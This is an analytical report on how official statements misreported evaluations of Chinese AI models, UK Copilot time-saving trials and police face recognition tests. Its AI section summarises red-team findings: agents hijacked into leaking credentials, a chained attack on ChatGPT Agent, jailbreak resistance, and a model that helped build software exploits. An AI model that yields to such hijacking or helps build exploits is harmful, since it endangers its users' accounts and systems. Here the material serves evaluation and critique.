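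CAISI's work also shows that American products can be hijacked. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two security holes in its ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a person's behalf, and combined them with a hijacking attack to get past the product's protections. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The difference between DeepSeek and the American models was large, but it was a difference of degree. In July 2026 CAISI tested a Chinese model, and no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it.

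Elsewhere in the release, NIST was more cautious than the Secretary. It wrote that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security, which is close to the full report's wording. But the release includes no general statement of the evaluation's limits, even though Daily Security Review reported that CAISI's researchers had called their findings preliminary and restricted them to the domains they tested.

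NIST updated the page on 20 November 2025 without explaining why, but did not correct the claims about cost, adoption or foreign AI. Quality Digest's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), a reprint from three weeks earlier, has the same findings, figures and quotation from Lutnick. The only substantive difference is in the description of CAISI's mandate, where the reprint has "foreign AI systems" and NIST's current page has "adversaries' AI systems". Quality Digest made small edits of its own, so it may have introduced that difference.

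### The critics

The harshest criticism came from Eric Hartford, a developer who openly makes models without safeguards. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Some of his objections are good, but others are factually wrong.

Hartford is right that hosted and self-hosted use carry different risks. People who use DeepSeek's app send their data to servers in China, while people who run the weights themselves send nothing to DeepSeek. The government did not separate these cases. Many readers of a warning about "foreign AI" would have thought first of their data going to Beijing, but CAISI's tests did not address that. Hartford also points out that CAISI reported no backdoors or spyware in the weights, though CAISI had not claimed there were any.

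But Hartford goes too far when he concludes that a model running locally is no security threat. That may be true of a chatbot with no access to anything, but an agent with access to email and the internet can be hijacked as easily on its owner's machine as anywhere else. The models that leaked credentials in CAISI's simulations were running locally.

Hartford's complaint about the choice of models is partly right. CAISI did not test Llama or Mistral, two well-known open-weight families, and testing more models would have shown whether weak safeguards were specific to DeepSeek or common among open-weight models. But CAISI did test gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and found it at least as hard to hijack as any of the DeepSeek models, so Hartford is wrong that it made no comparison with other open models. He also writes that CAISI claimed a higher price per token and gave no method, but CAISI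 compared the cost of completed work and published its method.

Hartford also objects that some of the benchmarks were private, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. This is a drawback, but developers cannot easily train on private tests, and CAISI's later tests of DeepSeek suggest that keeping some benchmarks private was worthwhile.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and the release described the result as a study of "American vs. adversary AI". Hartford takes this as proof that the evaluation was industrial policy. Such a mandate does determine whose models the evaluator tests and gives officials a reason to want a particular answer, but it doesn't make a score wrong. The better test is whether CAISI would publish a result that favoured a Chinese model, which it did within eight months.

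CAISI's report can be defended well against its critics on the grounds that its measurements were sound and its methods public. That doesn't defend the press release, whose problems are in the sentences officials added to the measurements. Members of Congress later used both those sentences and the scores.

### The evaluations that followed

CAISI published its next evaluations as technical web pages, without quoting a cabinet secretary or describing the President's plan. The new format must explain part of the change in tone, because a page of tables leaves little room for claims about dominance.

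CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking on 12 December 2025. It called the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models and only "a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. The evaluation gave censorship results by language, which the DeepSeek release had not. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, and it warned that the new censorship scores were "not directly comparable" with the old ones. Without that warning, a reader could easily have compared the 26 per cent with the earlier, lower figures and concluded that Chinese censorship was getting worse.

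CAISI's descriptions of the results were still inconsistent. Kimi solved 50.5 per cent of CVE-Bench tasks, nearly 14 points more than V3.1, and CAISI counted this as part of a modest improvement. A 12-point gap in software engineering had been among the largest American leads in the September release. CAISI also did not mention in its key findings that Kimi had the highest score in the table on one mathematics benchmark, ahead of GPT-5.

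#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get this figure, CAISI (2026) assumed that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between the model's single ability score and the task's difficulty score. It then found the scores that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five domains equally.

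V4 Pro scored 800, plus or minus 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93 per cent of the time. "Eight months behind" means that the American model closest to V4 Pro's level, GPT-5, was then about eight months old, not that DeepSeek is expected to catch up in eight months.

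The gap also varied between benchmarks, which a single number cannot show. V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

The estimated lag depends heavily on who picks the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. The gap was much wider on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench and another set of tasks that are not public. CAISI stated that it had committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. On cyber tasks alone, UK AISI put the gap at five months. That doesn't contradict CAISI's figure, which covers five domains, but a minister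 who announced that "China is eight months behind" would need to specify which abilities the figure covers.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. CAISI explained that it chose GPT-5.4 mini by ruling out American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only one. It also listed the prices it had used, named the two benchmarks it had excluded and gave its reasons for excluding them. Including these details would have improved the 2025 release.

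Even so, CAISI wrote in its heading that V4 "Costs Less Than Other Models Of Similar Capability", although the comparison again used only one American model. This overstatement favours DeepSeek, whereas the same one in September 2025 counted against it, so it looks more like a habit of overstating results in headings than a bias against Chinese companies.

#### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is the most careful of the series. It opens with a section on its scope and sources, and it compares CAISI's results with the claims of Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the model. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it came out, with overall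 abilities similar to those of an American model about six months older. In cyber tasks the gap was about four months, the same as in UK AISI's tests.

CAISI also included a warning that was missing in 2025. It had run the Chinese models on its own servers, and tests of the companies' online services might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". In the security tests, the American models had all the protections that the public gets, while the Chinese models had only those built into the weights, as they would for someone who runs them at home. In the capability tests, CAISI switched off some of the American models' protections, so the top American scores came from versions that ordinary customers cannot use.

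GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI noted that people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, whatever a test finds.

The web announcement, from CAISI (2026), repeats the report's executive summary almost word for word, but the summary leaves out a hijacking result from the body of the report. In the body, CAISI reported that none of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried had ever succeeded against GLM-5.2, though attacks tailored to the model did better. In the summary, CAISI wrote only that the model "appears potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models. That wording is far too weak for a result of zero, and it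 obscures the clearest evidence in the series that poor resistance to hijacking is not a general feature of Chinese AI.

Something similar happened a week later with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI tested jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute. The key findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model "significantly below" the best American ones. On the 32-step simulated attack that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to complete, in April, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes reported only further down that Kimi K3 had completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. That one success probably matters more than the average to a company deciding how soon to improve its defences, especially as Moonshot planned to release the weights within days.

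The institutes otherwise acknowledged how little they had tested. They called the assessment preliminary and explained that their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They also repeated the caveats AISI had given about the simulated network in its Mythos evaluation, and noted that the network was deliberately built with a route for the attacker.

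## How much time did AI assistants save public servants, and what did ministers say they saved?

From 2024, British public bodies gave tens of thousands of staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, and estimated how much time it saved them. The estimates range from about 12 minutes a day to 43. The government put the two highest, 43 minutes in the NHS and 26 in the civil service, in press releases. The 43-minute figure has been repeated the most widely, although it has the weakest support. All the estimates depend on staff's own reports of their work, and no evaluator timed a large group of people doing their ordinary jobs.

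### The NHS trial

The UK government announced the NHS result on 21 October 2025 in *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*. It said a trial involving more than 30,000 workers in 90 NHS organisations had found that Copilot "could save" an average of 43 minutes per person per day "or more", which it equated to five weeks a year. It also said a full roll-out could save up to 400,000 hours a month.

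The release doesn't explain its method or name the evaluator, and most readers would assume that 43 minutes was the average for those 30,000 workers. The only clue that the savings were self-reported is a quotation from Darren Hardman, Microsoft's chief executive for the UK and Ireland, who referred to "a reported 43 minutes". In the trade press, Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) stated that participants had estimated their own savings.

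A freedom of information request later led to the release of the report behind the figure. According to Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, the consultancy Accenture wrote the report and took the 43 minutes from 86 case studies, which the participating organisations had nominated as success stories. Elsewhere the report gives the number of case studies as 69. It also contains two lower estimates, 33 minutes a day and 4 hours a month, which works out at 12 or 13 minutes per working day.

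These details are second-hand, since Office Watch credits the magazine Private Eye with the story and doesn't reproduce Accenture's report. They deserve less confidence than figures from a published evaluation. Office Watch's headline, "The Real Number Is 12", also goes too far, because nobody has explained how Accenture arrived at 4 hours a month. That figure may be no better founded than the 43 minutes.

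If the account is right, the main problem is that the NHS organisations picked cases that had gone well, rather than the small number of cases. A random sample of 86 people would estimate the average saving to within about six minutes, even if individual savings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The average from the picked cases shows roughly what Copilot can save where it works best, and adding more cases chosen the same way would not make it an estimate for a typical nurse or ward clerk.

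Accenture sells Copilot deployment to the UK government, according to Office Watch, so it had a commercial interest in a high figure. That interest is a good reason to name the evaluator in the announcement. It doesn't show that Accenture inflated anything, and its report included lower estimates that officials could have used. The announcement could accurately have said, "In 86 case studies chosen by NHS organisations, staff estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 43 minutes a day."

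### 400,000 hours

The totals in the release are hard to reconcile with the daily figure of 43 minutes. Someone who saves 43 minutes on each of 220 working days, a normal year after leave and public holidays, saves about 158 hours a year, or 13 a month. That is 4.2 NHS working weeks of 37.5 hours. A person would have to work all 260 weekdays of the year to save the five weeks stated in the release.

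The total time saved depends on how many people use the tool. The table shows the monthly hours saved for three numbers of users, using each of the two figures for time saved per person.

| Users | Hours a month at 43 minutes a day | Hours a month at 4 hours a month each |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (the trial) | 394,000 | 120,000 |
| 100,000 (the base for the release's money estimate) | 1.3 million | 400,000 |
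| 505,000 (the 2026 roll-out) | 6.6 million | 2.0 million |

The government gave 400,000 hours as the saving from "a full roll-out" but didn't say how many users that meant. It mentioned 100,000 users only in the next paragraph, where it estimated the money saved. Two cells in the table are at or near 400,000. One is for the 30,000 trial participants saving 43 minutes a day, but that can hardly be a full roll-out, because more than 50,000 staff were already using Copilot, according to the same release. The other is for 100,000 users saving 4 hours a month, which gives exactly 400,000.

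The second explanation seems more likely. If it is correct, the government announced a saving per person taken from the success stories, then in the next sentence gave a total based on a saving less than a third as large. Dividing the 400,000 hours by the 100,000 users gives the lower figure, four hours each.

The release also itemises the hours. Copilot could save 83,333 hours a month on meeting notes, which is five minutes for each of one million meetings, and the NHS holds over a million online meetings a month. Email summaries account for 271,000 hours, or about a minute and a half for each of the 10.3 million emails mentioned in the release. A further 13,200 hours are not linked to any activity. The three items add up to 367,533 hours. They look like the result of another calculation, in which assumed savings were multiplied by the volume of NHS meetings and emails, though the government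 presented the 400,000 hours as "results from the trial".

The money estimate fits the higher saving better. The government wrote that with 100,000 users the NHS could save "hundreds of millions of pounds" a year. If the total were £200 million, the saving would be £2,000 per user. That values each hour saved at about £13 if users save 43 minutes a day, which is modest, or about £42 if they save 4 hours a month, which is high for administrative time. Readers could not tell from the release that its estimates of time and money may rest on different savings per person.

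Later accounts stated the claim more firmly. Government Transformation's *NHS trial* gives the total as "more than 400,000" hours, where the government had written "up to", and describes it as the 43 minutes scaled across the NHS. In June 2026 NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced that 505,000 staff would receive Copilot. It repeated the 43 minutes, added a saving of about two days a month, and attributed to the same trial a finding that a full roll-out could save "millions of hours" a month. For 505,000 people, both columns of the table give millions of hours, but only the 43 minutes gives close to two days per person. NHS England still wrote "could save", while Microsoft's own release (2026) said the trial had found that Copilot "saved users 43 minutes on administration per day".

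The government's web page for the October release shows no correction. In November 2026, NHS England took down a different set of claims, a list of trusts said to benefit from its data platform, according to *NHS England reportedly deletes misleading Palantir benefits list* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The civil service trial

On 2 June 2025, four months before the NHS announcement, ministers announced the results of a Copilot trial in the civil service, disclosing more than they later did for the NHS. The UK government's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* gave a headline figure of 26 minutes saved a day. According to a note to editors at the bottom, the figures came from "self-reported daily time savings".

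The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) gave Copilot licences to 20,000 people in 12 organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024, and surveyed them near the end. Respondents estimated how much time they saved per day on average by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS counted the top band as 60 minutes, which was cautious because those respondents had claimed more than that. It counted each of the other bands as its midpoint, so a band of 10 to 20 minutes would count as 15, and then took the average.

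According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 7,115 people responded, about 36 per cent of those with licences. The press office's note to editors wrongly described the savings as "averaged across the full cohort of 20,000 individuals", when nearly 13,000 of them had given no estimate. If those people had all saved nothing, the average for the cohort would be about 9 minutes. That is an extreme assumption, but there is evidence that respondents were unusually keen. Only 2 per cent of them had never used Copilot, while GDS's usage data show that around 20 per cent of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. A rough correction for that difference alone lowers the average from 26 minutes to about 21.

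The press office's other conversions partly contradict each other. GDS calculated that 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 working days over a year, which is more than two and a half working weeks. The release says "nearly 2 working weeks", probably because someone read 13 days as just under a fortnight. The headline therefore understated GDS's estimate. The release also equates the savings to "giving 1,130 people a full year back", which fits 13 days each for 20,000 people and a working year of 230 days. With two working weeks each, it would have been about 870. The 1,130 figure also includes the average saving for thousands of people who had never reported one.

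GDS warned in the body of its report that the savings were self-reported and that readers should consider them alongside other research on how reliable such figures are. But in the executive summary it wrote, without qualification, that participants "saved an average of 26 minutes a day". As with the UK's Frontier AI Trends Report, a press officer working from the summary would have missed the warning.

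Ministers also told Parliament about the trial on 2 June, in the written statement *AI in Government* (UK Parliament, 2025). They said it had "a robust methodology" and a "strong impact on time savings". They included the 17 per cent of users who had noticed no clear saving, which the press release left out. But they didn't mention the response rate or explain that the 26 minutes was an average of users' own estimates. Members could not look these up, because the statement promised the full report only "shortly".

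### Lower estimates from single departments

Three departments that took part in the cross-government trial also published their own evaluations. They used different methods, and two of them found smaller daily time savings.

#### Business and Trade

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) gave about 70 per cent of its 1,000 M365 Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, then asked everyone to keep a diary for a week in November 2024. For each task they did with Copilot, people recorded how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. DBT's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) draws on 300 of these diaries, a response rate of 32 per cent.

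DBT then made two deductions that GDS had not. It counted time as lost if someone discarded what Copilot produced, or if they took on the task only because they had Copilot. These deductions turned an apparent saving of 1.5 hours for generating an image into a loss of half an hour, but only reduced the saving for drafting a document from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

The department didn't publish a daily average, but its tables allow a rough estimate. Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of such tasks, then dividing the total among 300 people over five days, gives about 55 minutes per person per day. After deductions for unused output and extra work, the saving is about 25 minutes.

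In DBT's usage data, only 30 per cent of licence holders used Copilot on an average working day. They would each have to save nearly an hour and a half that day for the average across all licence holders to be 26 minutes. Some respondents to the GDS survey may have reported the time they saved on days when they used Copilot, in which case multiplying their answers by the number of working days in a year would give too high a total. Other departments may have used Copilot more than DBT did.

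To check the diaries, DBT watched and timed 11 people doing set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and had an analyst mark the results without knowing which were produced with Copilot. None of the other evaluations timed people directly.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
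| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making a slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The results for summaries and emails agree with the diaries, but those for data analysis and slides don't. Diary-keepers thought Copilot saved them over half an hour on a typical piece of data analysis, but the people DBT watched were slower with it and made more mistakes. They finished their slides faster, but with very poor accuracy. DBT concluded that the observed tasks showed "similar trends" to the diaries and that bias had probably had only a small effect. That is a generous conclusion, since two of the four tasks disagreed with the diaries. With five or six people per task, though, neither the agreement nor the disagreement provides much evidence, and DBT itself advised caution.

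#### Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) surveyed 1,716 staff who had Copilot and a comparison group of 2,535 who did not, chosen to match the first group by grade and business area. It then used regression, a statistical method, to adjust for differences between the groups in factors such as job role and enthusiasm for AI. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) puts the time saved at 19 minutes a day.

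The comparison group makes DWP's trial more reliable than GDS's, which relied only on users' own claims. But the DWP result could still be biased, because staff got licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues, DWP took no measurements before the trial began, and both groups reported on themselves. The trial did not include Jobcentre staff, so the result applies only to head-office work.

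The meaning of the 19-minute figure is also unclear. DWP describes it as a daily average "across 8 routine tasks", yet it estimates savings of 26 minutes for searching for information and 25 minutes for writing emails, which are two of those tasks. The eight savings can't add up to 19 minutes unless some other tasks took much longer with Copilot. The figure therefore looks like an average per task rather than a daily total. If so, it isn't directly comparable with the 26 minutes from GDS.

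The Department for Work and Pensions' publication page announcing the evaluation, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft Copilot 365 Trial* (2026), lists what the evaluation examined. It gives no headline number, so it contains no figure that could have been distorted.

#### HMRC

The tax authority, HMRC, gave out 3,000 Copilot licences at random across its job roles. Participants reported saving 2 to 3 per cent of their working week, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. For someone full-time, that is about 60 minutes a week, or 12 minutes a day. HMRC had adjusted the results for uneven use and for differences between people who did and did not answer the survey.

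Random allocation gives the tool to people who never asked for it, as a department-wide roll-out would, so HMRC's estimate is a better guide than the others to what an average employee would report. According to Collab365 Spaces, the HMRC figure is still self-reported, although Office Watch calls it "carefully measured" and contrasts it with the self-reported NHS figure.

### Why the numbers differ

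| Trial | Who received Copilot | Where the number comes from | Minutes per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS | More than 30,000 staff in 90 organisations | Reportedly 86 nominated success stories | 43 |
| Cross-government | 20,000 staff in 12 organisations | Average of users' estimates, 36 per cent responding | 26 |
| DWP | 3,549 volunteers and nominees | Users' reports compared with non-users' | 19 |
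| HMRC | 3,000 staff chosen at random | Users' estimates, adjusted for non-response and uneven use | About 12 |

The estimates fall as evaluators do more to include people who got little from the tool. This suggests that much of the gap between 43 and 12 minutes comes from who was included, rather than from anything special about hospitals or tax offices. That can't explain the whole gap, because the jobs also differed, and DBT warned that departments had designed their evaluations for their own purposes and that the findings were not comparable. For office staff using the Copilot of 2024 and early 2025, a reported saving of 10 to 25 minutes a day is a fair reading of the evidence.

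Copilot has also changed since then. Microsoft added features even during the cross-government trial, including agents that work from an organisation's own documents, but GDS left them out of its analysis. The NHS staff who received licences in 2026 may save more time than staff in these trials did, but the trials can't show whether they do.

### Asking people how much time they saved

There is a good case for using self-reports to measure time savings, because nobody can observe how long a task would have taken without the assistant. Usage logs only record that someone opened Copilot, but a person who writes the same kind of briefing every week can make a reasonable guess at the time saved. Surveys can also cover tasks that are hard to test under observation. Summarising meetings was the most common use in DBT's diaries, but the department couldn't find a practical way to test it in an observed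 session.

Respondents also reported drawbacks. DBT's diary-keepers, for example, said that scheduling took longer with Copilot. Comparisons within one survey can also be useful even when respondents exaggerate a good deal. In the cross-government trial, users estimated that they saved 24 minutes on drafting documents and 9 on tasks such as scheduling meetings. If everyone overstated by half, the saving on drafting would still be much larger, and a department could safely use the result to decide whom to train first.

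Shared bias is a problem when a minister needs the absolute number. Errors in different directions cancel out in a large survey, but a shared bias remains. If 7,000 people all overestimate by ten minutes, their average will be very precise and ten minutes too high. There are reasons to expect a shared bias here. DWP warned that people tend to give agreeable answers, and that those with strong opinions may be more likely to respond. In its survey, 77 per cent of users were "extremely interested" in keeping their licences, which gave them a motive to rate the tool generously. Users can also easily remember the half-hour that Copilot saved on a draft and forget the ten minutes they spent correcting it.

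### From minutes to productivity

Even a perfect measure of the time saved would not show that staff spent it on more valuable work, which is what ministers most wanted to announce. The NHS release said staff could "focus more effectively on frontline care", and the civil service release said people would have more time for "higher-value tasks". Users in the cross-government trial said they spent more time on strategic work, but GDS wrote that it could not identify how staff spent the time they saved. Some of DBT's interviewees used the time for more demanding work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

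DBT looked for signs of higher output and reported in its executive summary that it "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity". Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in those who had it, but the evaluators had interviewed only six such colleagues. DBT also wrote in the body of the report that productivity "was not a key aim of the evaluation" and that it had collected little data on it. The result is therefore only weak evidence that productivity did not improve.

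DBT's summary omits that qualification, and the press went further. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) was headlined "time savings but no productivity improvement", though the article itself stated the finding correctly. The headline gave opponents of the technology a line as quotable as the 26 minutes, and it also claimed more than the evaluators had found. Two weeks later, the department's own announcement, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), more neutrally described the evaluation as a study of Copilot's "risks and benefits".

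## Have official statements misreported tests of face recognition and age estimation?

The Copilot trials relied on staff's own estimates of the time they saved. Face recognition tests are easier to score because the tester knows who is in each photograph and can count the mistakes. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, has tested several of the programs that British police use or plan to use. Police forces and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, quoted many of the results correctly, but their statements about bias were much less reliable. Officials treated a failure to detect a difference between racial groups as proof that there was none, and later described a large racial disparity without giving any figures.

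### Match thresholds and false positives

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives the pair a similarity score. The police choose a match threshold, and the software reports a possible match when the score is above it. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches, but the software misses more of the people the police are looking for.

Testers therefore measure two rates. The hit rate is how often the software finds people who are on the list. The false positive rate is how often it reports a match for people who are not on it. Both depend on the threshold, and the false positive rate also rises with the length of the list, because every extra face is another chance for a false match.

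A large share of alerts can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose 30,000 people walk past a police camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. With a hit rate of 89 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 in 6,000, the police should expect about nine correct alerts and five false ones, so more than a third of the alerts would be wrong.

### The 2023 test of live cameras

Live face recognition checks passers-by against a watchlist. South Wales Police stopped using it after the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The force and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) then used Home Office funding to have the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) test the software, NEC's NeoFace.

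In the summer of 2022, NPL sent 405 people, mostly hired extras, past police cameras in London and Cardiff, then compared the recordings with about 178,000 custody photographs (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). Real watchlists are far shorter, but NPL needed a list this long to produce enough mistakes to study.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positive rate | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
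|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 89% | 0.30% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The 0.60 row comes from a run with adjusted face-detection settings, which raised the hit rate from 85 to 89 per cent. Mansfield estimated a false positive rate of about 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 at 0.60, the software's default threshold. He recommended that police use that threshold or a higher one where they could.

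#### "The same across race and gender"

When the report came out, the Met's director of intelligence, Lindsey Chiswick, said that at the force's setting "the performance is the same across race and gender", according to LBC's *Police hail improved accuracy of facial recognition tech as campaigners urge ban* (2023). Mansfield had found only that the differences at 0.60 were not statistically significant. The trade publication Counter Terror Business stated the faulty inference directly when it wrote that the differences were not significant, "meaning performance was the same".

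A difference between groups is statistically significant if one that large would rarely occur by chance when the groups are alike. "Rarely" usually means less than 5 per cent of the time. If a difference is not significant, the groups may be alike, or the test may have been too small to tell them apart.

In NPL's test the hit rate was 83 per cent for Black women and 90 per cent for the other groups. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance 5.1 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap of roughly zero to 14 percentage points. At the top of that range, the software would miss Black women on a watchlist more than twice as often as other people.

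False positives matter more to the public, and the test provided even less evidence about them. At a threshold of 0.60, the software falsely matched seven people, none of them White, although White participants made 45 per cent of the walks past the cameras. If everyone had been equally at risk, the chance that none of the seven would be White was 0.55 to the power of seven, or about 1.5 per cent. This calculation is rough and tests a pattern picked out after the results were known. Mansfield reported no significant imbalance at this threshold, but seven people are far too few to show that the risk was equal.

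At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 people, and the racial imbalance among them was significant. Mansfield warned that at settings that allow more false alerts, the alerts would probably affect Black and Asian people disproportionately. A higher threshold makes false matches rare for everyone, but it doesn't make the software better at telling Black faces apart.

Chiswick's claim is partly defensible. If false alerts are very rare, a difference between groups affects few people, and one of NPL's criteria for fairness was that any difference should not matter in practice. She could have said that false matches at the Met's setting were too rare for the test to show whether they affected some groups more than others. Mansfield was more careful seven weeks later, when he told MPs, "You could never show that there is no bias," according to the Science, Innovation and Technology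 Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

#### Age

South Wales Police went further than the Met. Its chief constable, Jeremy Vaughan, said the study confirmed that the force's use of the technology "does not discriminate on the grounds of gender, age or race", quoted in ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023). But Mansfield did find significant differences in the hit rate at 0.60 for one personal characteristic, age. The software recognised 84 per cent of people under 21 and 93 per cent of those over 42.

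Mansfield attributed the low rate for young people partly to the fact that most of them were police cadets who came on the most crowded day, when taller people hid shorter ones from the camera. That doesn't explain why people over 42 also did significantly better than those between 21 and 42.

In its October factsheet *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023), the Home Office correctly wrote that NPL had found no statistically significant differences "based on gender or ethnicity". The new version, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), has "age, gender or ethnicity", and the addition of "age" makes the statement false. The Home Office's illustrated guide for the public, *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025), explains thresholds clearly but makes the same mistake about age.

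PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition* reported that most forces with this software now use a higher threshold, 0.64, where NPL saw no false matches. But NPL published no hit rates by age for 0.64, so the claim about age still lacks support. The 2025 factsheet also gives the chance of spotting someone on a watchlist as 89 per cent, directly after a sentence about "the settings police use", although the hit rate in the test was 79 per cent at 0.64. According to PoliticsHome, the Home Office keeps no record of the settings that forces choose, so it may not have been able to check the factsheet's sentence about them.

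The same factsheet gives the chance of a false alert as 1 in 6,000 "at worst", but that figure is an average over everyone in the test. Mansfield also estimated the rate for each group, using a watchlist typical of the Met at a threshold of 0.60. The rate was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men and 1 in 4,700 for Black women, but below 1 in 10,000 for White men and White women. The drafter may have used "at worst" to refer to the longer of two watchlists in the report, since the rate for a list of 1,000 was only 1 in 60,000. A Black reader would still take 1 in 6,000 as the upper limit of their own risk. The Home Office added that false alerts had been much rarer in practice, which is what a higher threshold would produce.

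### The Police National Database

In a retrospective search, an investigator submits a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software lists the custody photographs most similar to that photograph. NPL also tested NEC's software on this task in 2023, and the software ranked the right person first in every search.

The Home Office's 2023 factsheet reported this as "100% accuracy in identifying a correct match with no false matches". The claim of "no false matches" has no basis in the test. The 100 per cent figure covers only searches for people who were in the database. NPL applied no threshold and had the software return 200 candidates per search, so nearly every face on every list belonged to someone other than the person being searched for. NPL also checked separately for wrong matches with high scores and found ten cases, excluding a pair of identical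 twins, in which photographs of two different people scored above 0.60. Mansfield also warned that the test photographs were of good quality and that results might be worse with poorer images. The factsheet omitted this warning, although it said elsewhere that police typically search with footage from security cameras, phones and doorbells.

Some of the overstatement began with NPL, in statements that were only about hits. Its summary called retrospective search equitable because the hit rate was the same for every group, and Mansfield told MPs that a test with no errors was "not showing any bias at all". The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, on a police science website, then reported "no demographic performance variation" for these searches, also referring only to hits.

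The perfect score also did not apply to the software police used for most purposes. According to the 2023 factsheet, all forces use the face search on the Police National Database. That search runs on a program from another company, Cognitec, and NPL had not yet tested that program. Even the Met was relying on the national database for its retrospective searches in May 2023, as Chiswick told MPs at the same hearing.

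#### What the database test found

The Home Office commissioned a test of the Cognitec software in the winter of 2023. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. NPL reused the photographs from the earlier study and ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database of about 180,000 images. The last four columns of the table below show how often those searches returned a wrong face.

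| Threshold | Hit rate | All false positives | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

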